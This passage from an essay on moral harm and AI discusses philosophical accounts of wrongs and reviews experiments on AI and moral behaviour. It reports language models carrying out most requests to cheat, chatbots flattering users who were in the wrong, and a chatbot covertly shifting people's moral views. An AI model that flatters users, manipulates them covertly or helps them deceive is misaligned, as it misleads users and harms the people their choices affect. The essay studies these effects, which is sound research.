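Feinberg required both conditions to limit how far the state can interfere in people's lives. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he identified liberalism with the view that only wrongful harm and wrongful offence to others are good reasons for making something a crime, and that neither is a good reason if the person affected consented.

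Leila's case meets only one of the conditions. The bank wronged her, but the ethnicity check didn't set back her interest in getting a loan. She may also have an interest in fair consideration, and many people would be angry to learn that a bank had treated them this way, even if its decision would have been the same. But if being treated rightly is itself an interest, every wrong sets back an interest, and Feinberg's second condition no longer excludes anything.

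Feinberg's account does help with another question, whether software can wrong anybody. In a separate essay, he writes that nature and bad luck can block a person's interests, but that only human beings can "invade" them, individually or in groups and organizations. On that view, if anyone invaded Leila's interests, it was the bank and not the program.

### Discrimination that makes nobody worse off

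Slavny and Parr (2015) argue in *Harmless Discrimination* that discrimination can be wrong even when it does no harm. They disagree with the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who holds that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off. They imagine Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge who turns down applicants with dark skin because she dislikes being near them. She also gets each of them an extra place at Oxford, which the applicants like just as much as Cambridge. She hides this so well that it doesn't encourage anyone else to discriminate.

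Helen makes sure that her applicants lose nothing, and she would stop if she couldn't find them places. Slavny and Parr think that she still wrongs them. A defender of the harm-based view can reply that she does them a small, local harm, an affront to their dignity, and then compensates them for it. So Slavny and Parr add a case in which a racist member of a hiring panel votes against a candidate because of her skin colour. His colleagues have already agreed to appoint her, so his vote changes nothing. One could count the affront in his vote as a harm too, but "harm" would then mean much the same as "wrong".

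Perhaps these examples persuade us because we dislike Helen and the voter, not because they wronged anyone. Parr (2019) argues in *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination* that the discriminator's reasons matter as well as the outcomes. That view is hard to apply to AI. If someone at Leila's bank chose to use ethnicity, there is a motive to object to. But a model can also pick up an ethnic pattern from old lending records without anybody noticing, in which case nobody involved may have had a bad motive.

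Deborah Hellman's account depends less on motives. She argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans someone, meaning it expresses a lower view of their worth and comes from a person with more power. Secrecy doesn't excuse it because, as Bengtson explains, Hellman asks what an act would express if people knew about it. Leila's rejection would then demean her even if the bank deleted the records.

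### Hampton on what a wrong expresses

Jean Hampton reached a similar view by thinking about punishment. In *Correcting Harms Versus Righting Wrongs* (1992), she argued that wrongdoing does something to its victims besides leaving them injured or poorer. As Gero (2010) explains in *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation*, Hampton reasoned that all human beings have equal worth, which entitles them to certain treatment. Someone who deliberately ignores those entitlements denies that worth, much as a person who burned the Book of Kells, a famous medieval manuscript, would deny that it was precious.

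Hampton thought that no one could really lose their worth, but that a wrong makes the victim appear worth less, which she called diminishment. The wrong causes what she called moral injury, either by keeping people from what their worth entitles them to or by weakening the acknowledgement of that worth. Gero gives the example of a white farmer who spits on black farmhands in front of others. The farmhands suffer very little physical harm, but the farmer sends a message about their worth to the onlookers and perhaps to the farmhands themselves.

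Leila was entitled to the same terms as other applicants, and the ethnicity check denied her that, but nobody saw it happen. If moral injury requires somebody to get the impression that she is worth less, a secret check may cause no moral injury. Gero's solution is that an act can wrong a person by what it expresses, whatever its effects, and with that amendment Hampton's account fully covers Leila's case.

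Hampton's argument fits accidental bias less well, because in Gero's reconstruction it begins with an intentional violation. Dagger (2011), in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*, points out that tax evasion and speeding don't look much like attempts to degrade anyone. Hampton's answer for tax evaders was that they act as though they were worth more than the people who pay. One could similarly say that a bank that never tests its model for ethnic bias acts as though fairness to some customers weren't worth the price of a test. This is convincing if the bank had reason to suspect a problem, but less so for a small lender that bought a well-tested product in good faith.

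Hampton also used "harm" only for disruptions to a person's well-being, including their body, mind, plans and resources. So her work helps explain what is wrong with how Leila was treated, but gives little support for calling it a harm.

### The applicant, the loan officer and the colleague who objects

People use "moral harm" to mean at least three things, and all of them could happen at Leila's bank. The bank wrongs Leila. A loan officer who has relied on the software for years may stop questioning its rejections. A colleague who knows about the ethnicity check but has to sign the letters anyway may feel sickened.

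The wrong to Leila is one of many that AI can do to people. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, distinguish paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination, and complain that discussions of AI ethics tend to lump such problems together as "bias" or "fairness". They start from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are able to do and be. The things people do and are, such as reading, seeing friends and holding a job, are called functionings.

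Let Q be all the combinations of functionings open to a person, and Q* the ones that keep the person above a minimum on every basic capability, such as health, practical reason and affiliation with others. The best lives available by the person's own values form a set M. A life is in M if no other available life beats it, where beating it means being at least as good in every respect the person cares about and better in one. London and Heidari then propose two conditions that any permissible interaction has to meet:

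- Q* must not become empty, so the person must still have some way of living above all the minimums.
- For every life b in M, there must still be an available life b′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b), where v is the person's own valuation. The interaction may remove options, but not the best ones unless it leaves something at least as good.

Their example of an elderly woman whose family installs a monitoring device shows how the wrongs differ. Installing it is unjustified paternalism if the family puts her safety first but she has thought it through and cares more about her privacy. It becomes coercion if they threaten to stop helping her unless she accepts the device, and deception if they hide how much it records.

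Exploitation serves someone else's material gain. London and Heidari's examples include "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices that suit the company, and low pay for workers who help build AI systems. Domination, the broadest of the five, means that one party has enough power over another to get its way regardless of what the other person values. Exploitation and unjustified paternalism are both forms of domination.

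Interfering with someone is sometimes permissible. If a friend is about to board the wrong train and there is no time to explain, you can pull them back. London and Heidari allow this when you know what the person would choose, they are missing some fact, you can't tell them in time, and the interference is less bad for them than the mistake would be. They think such cases are rare. Their AI examples are mostly restrictions people place on themselves, such as software that stops its owner from sending messages while drunk.

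The two conditions work well for the monitoring device, since it takes away a private life that the woman valued. Leila's case is harder. The loan wasn't open to her before or after the ethnicity check, so her best available lives are the same and the second condition holds. London and Heidari could argue that the first fails, because they follow Nussbaum in thinking that affiliation requires being treated as an equal with dignity. But it fails only if Leila has no decent life left open to her, and one racist rejection hardly leaves her without one. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so her treatment may still be wrong for some other reason that the formal model doesn't explain.

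The loan officer's problem is a loss of skill. London and Heidari mention Aristotle's observation that people acquire traits by first acting in the relevant way, as an adult learns to read by practising. If fair judgement also comes from practice, people could gradually lose it when software does the judging for them. Philosophers call this moral deskilling. Experiments on how AI changes people's behaviour offer some evidence on whether it happens.

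Whether deskilling harms the loan officer is a separate question, and Feinberg listed harm to character among the hard cases for his theory. Someone who grows callous may be untroubled by it and even get promoted. But an assessor can take deskilling seriously without settling this question. Airlines have good reason to care whether pilots can still fly by hand, because passengers may need them to. Similarly, later applicants may need a loan officer who can spot an unfair rejection.

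The clinical name for the colleague's distress is also "moral injury". The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term in 1994 for the distrust, demoralization and isolation of some Vietnam veterans. The Moral Injury Project's *What is Moral Injury?* describes it as damage to a person's conscience when they commit, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their own moral beliefs. Hampton's moral injury happens to the victim of a wrong, while the clinical kind usually happens to a perpetrator or bystander, although Litz and Walker (2025) also include victims.

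DAV, an American veterans' charity, reports that the American Psychiatric Association added moral problems, including moral injury, to its diagnostic manual in September 2025. The science of moral injury is not settled. Litz (2025), who helped develop the concept, calls for "epistemic humility" about it and for better hypotheses and measurement. *Moral Injury, Moral Identity and Warfighting* rejects the standard view and argues that moral injury involves caring deeply about things worth caring about.

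Distress of this sort fits easily into a safety assessment that already covers psychological harm, but it would be a poor measure of wrongdoing. If nobody in an office cared about Leila, the staff would report no moral injuries, and the office would look safer than one where people were distressed about her.

### When a chatbot changes what someone cares about

Some effects of AI lie between psychological and moral harm. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) propose the term "affective safety" for risks that exist, or take their particular form, only because people have emotions. They define an affective harm as an effect on someone's emotional life that sets back their psychological wellbeing, undermines their emotional autonomy, impairs their control over their emotions, or affects their ability to act in the world as themselves. Such an effect counts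 as a harm whether or not the person recognises it as one, and a system can cause it while working normally.

A chatbot that deepens a user's depression causes psychological harm by any definition. Ifländer and colleagues describe a more difficult case, affective self-alienation, in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than the person's own history. Imagine a man who talks every evening to a companion chatbot that is always patient and always agrees. After a year, his sister's troubles bore him. He isn't distressed, and he may even be happier than before. It is also hard for him to notice the change, because it has altered the feelings that would have made him sense something was missing.

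On the counterfactual account, he is harmed if well-being includes close relationships, but not if it is only a matter of how people feel. His sister has a simpler complaint, and Ifländer and colleagues count losses like hers as harms to third parties. They also discuss systems that persistently misread the emotions of particular social groups. That is closer to Leila's case, since these systems treat people worse because of who they are.

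But a change in what someone feels isn't bad just because it came from outside. Therapy, marriage and good novels also change what people feel, and few of us would want to prevent that. The change seems more worrying if the system was built to hold the man's attention and he never agreed to become a different sort of brother, but then the complaint is partly about manipulation. If a user is suffering, the category of psychological harm already covers the case. A user who is content but cares less about other people is most like the loan officer who has stopped asking whether a decision is fair.

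### Should wrongs be someone else's job?

A safety engineer could agree that the bank wronged Leila and still think her case should go to lawyers or an ethics board. On this view, there was no harm to prevent because she lost nothing. This view needn't belittle wrongs. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) lists harm as only one of five kinds of reason why influencing people might be unethical. The others are secrecy, reduced agency, violations of privacy, and serving interests other than those of the person influenced.

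The objection seems right about the ordinary meaning of "harm", but accepting it would divide the work oddly. One inspection of the bank's software would identify all 1,000 people rejected for their ethnicity. The safety assessor would then keep the files of the 300 who earned enough for a loan and pass the other 700 to a colleague in ethics. It makes more sense for one person to handle the ethnicity check. The objection is stronger for wrongs that an ordinary safety assessment would miss, such as a subtle deception that leaves its victim no worse off.

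One reply is to define "harm" more broadly. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) defines ethical harm as any adverse effect or damage and lists 66 types of it. It checks its eleven main categories against eleven ethical theories so that the list works for people with different values. Leila's case still doesn't fit easily, because the list puts algorithmic discrimination against an individual under financial or occupational harm, and she lost neither money nor a job.

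Khan and Prithula report moderate or strong consensus among the theories for every category. But they scored each theory's support from 0 to 3 and tested whether the average was above zero. No theory scored zero for any category, so a positive result was almost certain.

Widening "harm" also gives the state more reasons to interfere if, as John Stuart Mill argued, society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The philosopher Stephen McLeod and a co-author defend a narrower concept based on people's needs rather than their attitudes. On their view, Leila's anger if she found out wouldn't make her treatment a harm. Someone could still argue that people need equal standing, which would reopen the question of whether she was harmed.

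The other reply is to keep the definition of "harm" unchanged and have safety cover some wrongs as a separate category. An assessor would list "ethnicity decided an application" among the outcomes to prevent, next to "the system exposed customers' bank details". This seems the better option because it doesn't require anyone to pretend that Leila is poorer or sadder than she is, and engineers can count wrongful decisions per thousand as easily as they count faults.

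Severity is harder to assess. Engineers accept small risks in return for benefits, but many people would object to trading one customer's equal treatment for faster service to the rest. For this reason, London and Heidari avoid putting everything on a single scale and instead set minimums that an interaction must meet. A safety assessment could likewise set limits on certain wrongs rather than weigh them against benefits. But a model can infer ethnicity from many seemingly innocuous details, so a limit of exactly zero might rule out every lending model and perhaps every human loan officer.

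### Who decides what counts as a wrong?

If AI safety covered wrongs as well as harms, engineers would face more moral questions than they already do when they call a risk acceptable. But harm may not be a morally neutral concept either. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, discusses Joseph Raz's view that judgements about harm depend on judgements about people's rights and duties. If Raz is right, we have to decide what a bank owed someone before we can say it harmed them by refusing a loan.

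In the debate over concept creep, Niemi and Young (2016) write that classing an event as harm usually depends on identifying one party as the offender and the other as the victim. They regard controversy over words like "harm" as inevitable, because where we draw the boundaries affects people's lives.

Some wrongs are much less controversial than others. London and Heidari argue that people who disagree about the good life still share an interest in being free to form, pursue and revise their own plans. That interest gives them all a reason to object to coercion and deception. It is less helpful for deciding whether a chatbot may comfort a widow in her dead husband's voice, or whether a lending model may favour applicants from a disadvantaged group. Slavny and Parr think affirmative action can treat an individual unfairly and still be justified overall, but others would dispute either claim.

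An assessor doesn't have to resolve these arguments to write a useful report. The bank's assessor could state that ethnicity determined the outcome of 1,000 applications, and that 700 of them would have had the same outcome anyway because of income. A regulator could act on all 1,000, whether or not it thought Leila had suffered a harm.

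## Does using AI change how people behave morally?

People can behave worse when they use AI, at least in short experiments. It is harder to show that AI damages their capacity to judge and act morally, which is one meaning of "moral harm". The clearest evidence about behavior comes from research on cheating.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants did the die-roll task, a common laboratory test of honesty in which people see a die roll on a screen, report the number, and earn the number they report in US cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts real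 behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had a simple program report the rolls for them, and each instructed it in a different way.

| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
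| Rules | Stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same. In the first experiment, the odds of being honest were about 13 times as high in the first two groups as in the last two. In the second, they were about 20 times as high.

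Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine instead of spelling out a lie such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".

The scoring probably exaggerates the dial's effect on cheating. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random had a six in seven chance of being counted as a cheat. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared the numbers reported, although careless settings would have raised those too. Carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation, because participants who used the dial or the training data were also more likely to cheat as much as possible.

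The results were less dramatic when people gave instructions in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no reliable difference between the instructions for humans and for machines. In a similar study, participants had to declare earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of the income and machines to declare 82.9%.

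The AI agents carried out requests to cheat much more often than the human agents did. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In the tax task, compliance was around 60% across the four models. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

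So AI could increase dishonesty without making anyone's character worse. A manager who wants false expense claims filed needs a willing clerk, and some clerks refuse. If software files the claims instead, no clerk can refuse, so more false claims may be filed even if the manager is no more dishonest than before.

### Do flattering chatbots make people less willing to apologise?

Chatbots often tell people that they did nothing wrong. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

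The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. On a seven-point scale, people who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than people who got the disapproving one.

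The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. After a flattering reply, participants rated themselves 1.55 to 2.07 points more in the right and were 1.04 to 1.34 points less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues also analysed participants' letters to the other person. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

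In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, some participants believed that a person had written the reply, but this made no significant difference to its influence. So a friend who always takes your side might do the same harm, though models take your side more often than people do and are available at any hour.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral comparison group. Half the participants got flattery and half got criticism, so the gap between 75% and 50% could arise because flattery discourages apologies, because criticism prompts them, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval.

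Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides, a challenging one, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Afterwards, the flattered group was slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The effect size was d = 0.20, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

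The study found almost no effect on the more moral measures. Flattery didn't reduce intellectual humility (d = 0.01), and it didn't reliably make people rate themselves more favourably than the average person (d = 0.06). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

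Blame and perspective-taking differ from willingness to apologise, so these null results don't refute Cheng and colleagues. But they make it more likely that criticism produced a good part of the difference in the earlier experiments.

Warning people about flattery doesn't seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement could also harm their relationships. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot a little (d between −0.11 and −0.18). None of the banners reliably changed how right people felt or whether they meant to make amends, although the data can't rule out a small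 effect on how right they felt. Every participant got flattery, so the experiment tests a remedy but doesn't replicate the original effect.

### Can AI advice change moral judgements?

Much of the research on moral advice uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, you can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, you have to push a stranger into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger.

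For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers before asking for their own view. The advice shifted judgements in both versions of the trolley dilemma they tested, and in the version where one person is pushed off a bridge, it changed which side had the majority. Yet 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

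Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it probably left the most attentive readers. They also didn't include a group that received no advice.

In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) compared 1,814 Japanese participants, who received advice on one of four problems, with 111 people who had answered without advice in a survey three weeks earlier. Advice affected answers to the switch version of the trolley problem (Cramér's V = 0.264, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). It had no significant effect on answers to the bridge version (V = 0.092). Perhaps people who feel strongly that pushing a stranger is wrong give little weight to a chatbot's advice.

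AI counterarguments may change people's moral judgements more than AI advice does. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants read AI arguments against their first answer to the trolley problem. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgement in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version, which wasn't a significant difference. Some might have changed their minds on a second look even without the arguments.

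Two 2026 studies tested whether the changes last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. The 124 participants answered 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that.

The researchers calculated two scores for each person, using a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a better overall outcome, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both outlooks reject the act. If *I* is the share of acts that a person rejects in the first set and *C* is the share in the second, then:

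- The consequences score is U = C − I.
- The rules score is D = I / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects nine of ten acts when the benefit is small, but only five of ten when it is large, scores U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Because the two are scored separately, a person's attachment to rules (D) can rise without their concern for consequences (U) falling.

Each chatbot moved people towards its outlook. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on the rules score and d = 0.98 on the consequences score. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. A second experiment, with 274 people, included a group that had no chatbot. Compared with that group, the rules chatbot raised the rules score by d = 0.77, and the consequences chatbot raised the consequences score by d = 0.67.

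These effects are large, but the follow-up test used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed, so they may have simply remembered their conclusions. In the second experiment, higher rules scores were associated with less support for new policies, from mandatory vaccination to abortion freedom, so the chatbot's influence may extend beyond the dilemmas. But participants rated the policies straight after the discussions, and the analysis can't establish that the change in moral outlook caused the change in support.

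*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 53 people in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned after two weeks. Each person discussed four everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their view, and four others with a neutral chatbot. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating of how immoral the act was fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 6.81. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

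High ratings fell and low ratings rose after people used the chatbot, but this design could produce that pattern without any influence from the chatbot, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. The overall effect on how much punishment people wanted had disappeared by the follow-up.

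The two studies suggest that a chatbot can change a moral opinion for at least two weeks, but the change isn't necessarily harmful. Few people would say that a philosophy course had harmed a student by making her more sympathetic to utilitarianism. The secrecy in Teng and colleagues' experiment is more troubling, and so is Krügel and colleagues' finding that people didn't notice the influence, because people are less likely to go back and check an argument if they don't know it changed their minds.

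### Strain on people who work with AI

AI may also affect the people who have to work alongside it, for example by causing moral injury, which in the clinical sense means distress at a violation of one's own moral beliefs. There is much less evidence for these effects.

The most developed argument concerns soldiers. In a chapter on civilian deaths in war, Devitt (2022) distinguishes "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions, and "cooked apples", decent people in a situation that makes it very hard to act well. On Devitt's account, we can fairly blame people only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and had control over their decision. Suppose an officer has a minute to approve a target and can't see why the software picked it. The officer may meet none of these conditions, but if civilians die, the public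 will probably want someone to be punished.

Devitt thinks such operators could become detached from what they do, or could suffer moral injury because they feel responsible for something they barely controlled. These predictions are almost opposite, so an army would need to know which was happening before it could help. The chapter proposes ways to find out, such as interview questions about who felt responsible for a decision. But its claims about operators rest on argument. Devitt also thinks well-designed AI could help protect civilians.

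Fearnley and colleagues worry that clinicians left with only the hard cases will burn out. This is also a prediction, and a plausible one, but burnout isn't the same as moral injury. A doctor can be exhausted by difficult cases and still believe that every patient got the right care. Moral injury would be more likely if the automated system left her so little time that she had to send people home against her better judgement.

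Content moderators review violent or abusive material so that platforms can remove it or train software to detect it, and this work can traumatize them. A moderator might also suffer moral injury, which is a separate problem, after having to leave a cruel post online because the rules allowed it. A survey that measured only trauma symptoms couldn't distinguish the two.

Doctors and soldiers suffered moral injury long before AI, so a convincing study would have to compare similar workers with and without it.

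### Why might AI have these effects?

Vague instructions are the best-supported cause of the dishonesty, because Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to different ways of instructing the machine. Distance from the act may also matter, since honesty fell from 95% to about 75% even when participants had to write out exact rules. The researchers hadn't expected that drop.

People can also distance themselves from a moral choice by delegating it to another person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people chose someone else to decide how much to give away. They tended to choose those who would give least, and donations fell. It also describes work by Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with a person,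 possibly because nobody was there to think badly of them.

Diffused responsibility, where people feel less responsible because others share the decision, is central to Devitt's worry about military operators, but it is harder to demonstrate. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. We therefore know that delegation changed what participants did, but not whether it made them feel less responsible.

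Lost practice, as with the loan officer who stops questioning the software's rejections, is the least tested of these mechanisms, and none of these experiments tests it. Lyu and colleagues did take the chatbot away before the final test, but they measured whether people kept an opinion, not whether they had become worse at forming one. A proper test would follow people who had relied on AI for moral decisions for months, then compare their unaided judgement with that of similar people who hadn't.

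*To cheat or not to cheat?* found that undergraduates who depended more on AI also reported more academic dishonesty. Feeling in control of the AI didn't protect them, but those who critically checked its output were less dependent on it (β = −0.285, a moderate association). The study is correlational, so students who are willing to cheat may come to depend on AI, rather than dependence leading them to cheat.

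### Do these changes amount to a change in character?

Character is a person's tendency to act in certain ways across many situations and over years. The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks, and most measured ratings or intentions. To show that delegation makes people less honest, researchers would have to find that participants who had used the profit dial later cheated more when they reported their own rolls, because a person can cheat with the dial and be honest without it while their character stays the same.

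Small effects might accumulate, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest in their three-week study, especially since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. They might also level off or fade as people learn to discount flattery. The null result on humility is mild evidence against rapid moral decline, but we can't use it to predict the effects of ten years of daily use.

A safety assessor can already act on the cheating experiments. If a company's expense software lets staff "maximize reimbursement" with one click, false claims may rise even if employees are as honest as before. The assessor can compare claims made with and without that option, and recommend removing it if it increases false claims.

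### Can AI improve moral conduct?

Some of the same experiments suggest that using AI can change how people behave morally. If criticism caused part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, a chatbot that sometimes disagrees with users could lead more of them to apologise. Teng and colleagues' chatbot could make people stricter as well as more lenient. Among the 26 participants it pushed towards strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later.

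Delegation can also improve behavior. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. So the effect of delegation probably depends on the task and on how people instruct the machine.

Developers can also make models less likely to help users cheat. Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked on GPT-4, but the other three models still usually complied with requests to cheat. It would be hard to write a separate ban for every kind of dishonesty. A simpler measure is to let people do the task themselves, which 74% of participants said they would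 prefer in future.

Commercial pressure may work against better chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who preferred the flattering chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

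It is also hard to say what a better chatbot should do. A stricter moral judgement is better only if the earlier one was too lenient, and some people apologise too readily. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the chatbot was given only one side of each quarrel, so some participants who decided not to apologise may have been right.

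## Why does the harm AI does depend on the sector that uses it?

Software that turns speech into text sometimes adds words that nobody said. In the transcript of a cookery podcast, an invented sentence is a nuisance. Doctors now use similar software to write up consultations, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* mentions research that found invented medical treatments in patients' records. The same fault can do more harm there because the next doctor to read the record may act on the error.

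Safety engineers have long said that safety depends on the setting. Five questions help an assessor decide what to look for there:

- What is the work for?
- What duties do the people doing it owe, and to whom?
- Who bears the cost of an error?
- Who can catch the error in time?
- What remedy is there afterwards?

An AI transcription error can do more harm in a medical record than in a podcast transcript. The podcast transcript is a convenience, its producer owes readers very little, and anyone puzzled by a sentence can play the recording. A medical record guides treatment, and the doctor owes the patient a duty of care. The patient suffers if the record is wrong but may never read it, and a correction comes too late if the patient has already taken the wrong drug.

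As with the triage app, the answers can change while the software stays the same. If a clinic sent patients their notes the same evening, some would notice a treatment listed that they never had. If the clinic deleted its recordings, nobody could check a disputed sentence against what was said.

*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a recent catalogue of harms, comes close to having a category for sectoral harm. One of its five categories is "downstream application harms", which covers high-stakes decisions, education, and professional and creative work. Such categories are only a rough guide, because two hospitals can give different answers to the same question.

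Medicine, schools, courts and public benefits differ on all five. The table gives typical answers for one kind of work in each.

| | Colonoscopy clinic | Maths class | Court | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find growths before they become cancer | Teach pupils to do maths unaided | Settle a dispute according to law | Pay people what the law entitles them to |
| Main duty | Doctor to patient | Teacher to pupil | Lawyer to client and to the court | Official to claimant and to the public |
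| Who bears an error | The patient, perhaps years later | The pupil, in the exam or afterwards | Either side in the case | The claimant's family |
| Who can catch it | Hardly anyone, on the day | The teacher, with a test that excludes AI | The other side's lawyer or the judge | A caseworker or an appeal court |
| Remedy | Treatment, if a later examination finds the growth in time | More teaching | Correction, fines, appeal | Repayment and compensation |

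### Doctors who get used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen, which helps doctors while the tools are on. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a randomized trial in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

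Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with AI-free examinations from the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

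When a doctor misses an adenoma, the patient goes home reassured and nobody notices the mistake. But the study only compared two periods, so AI may not have caused the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, lists several other possibilities in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

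It makes no difference to a patient with a missed growth whether the doctor lost a skill or a habit, but it affects the remedy, since a clinic might restore a habit with a reminder. It is also unclear how much damage the drop in detection did. The average number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination was 0.062 before the drop and 0.063 after.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%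 without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first.

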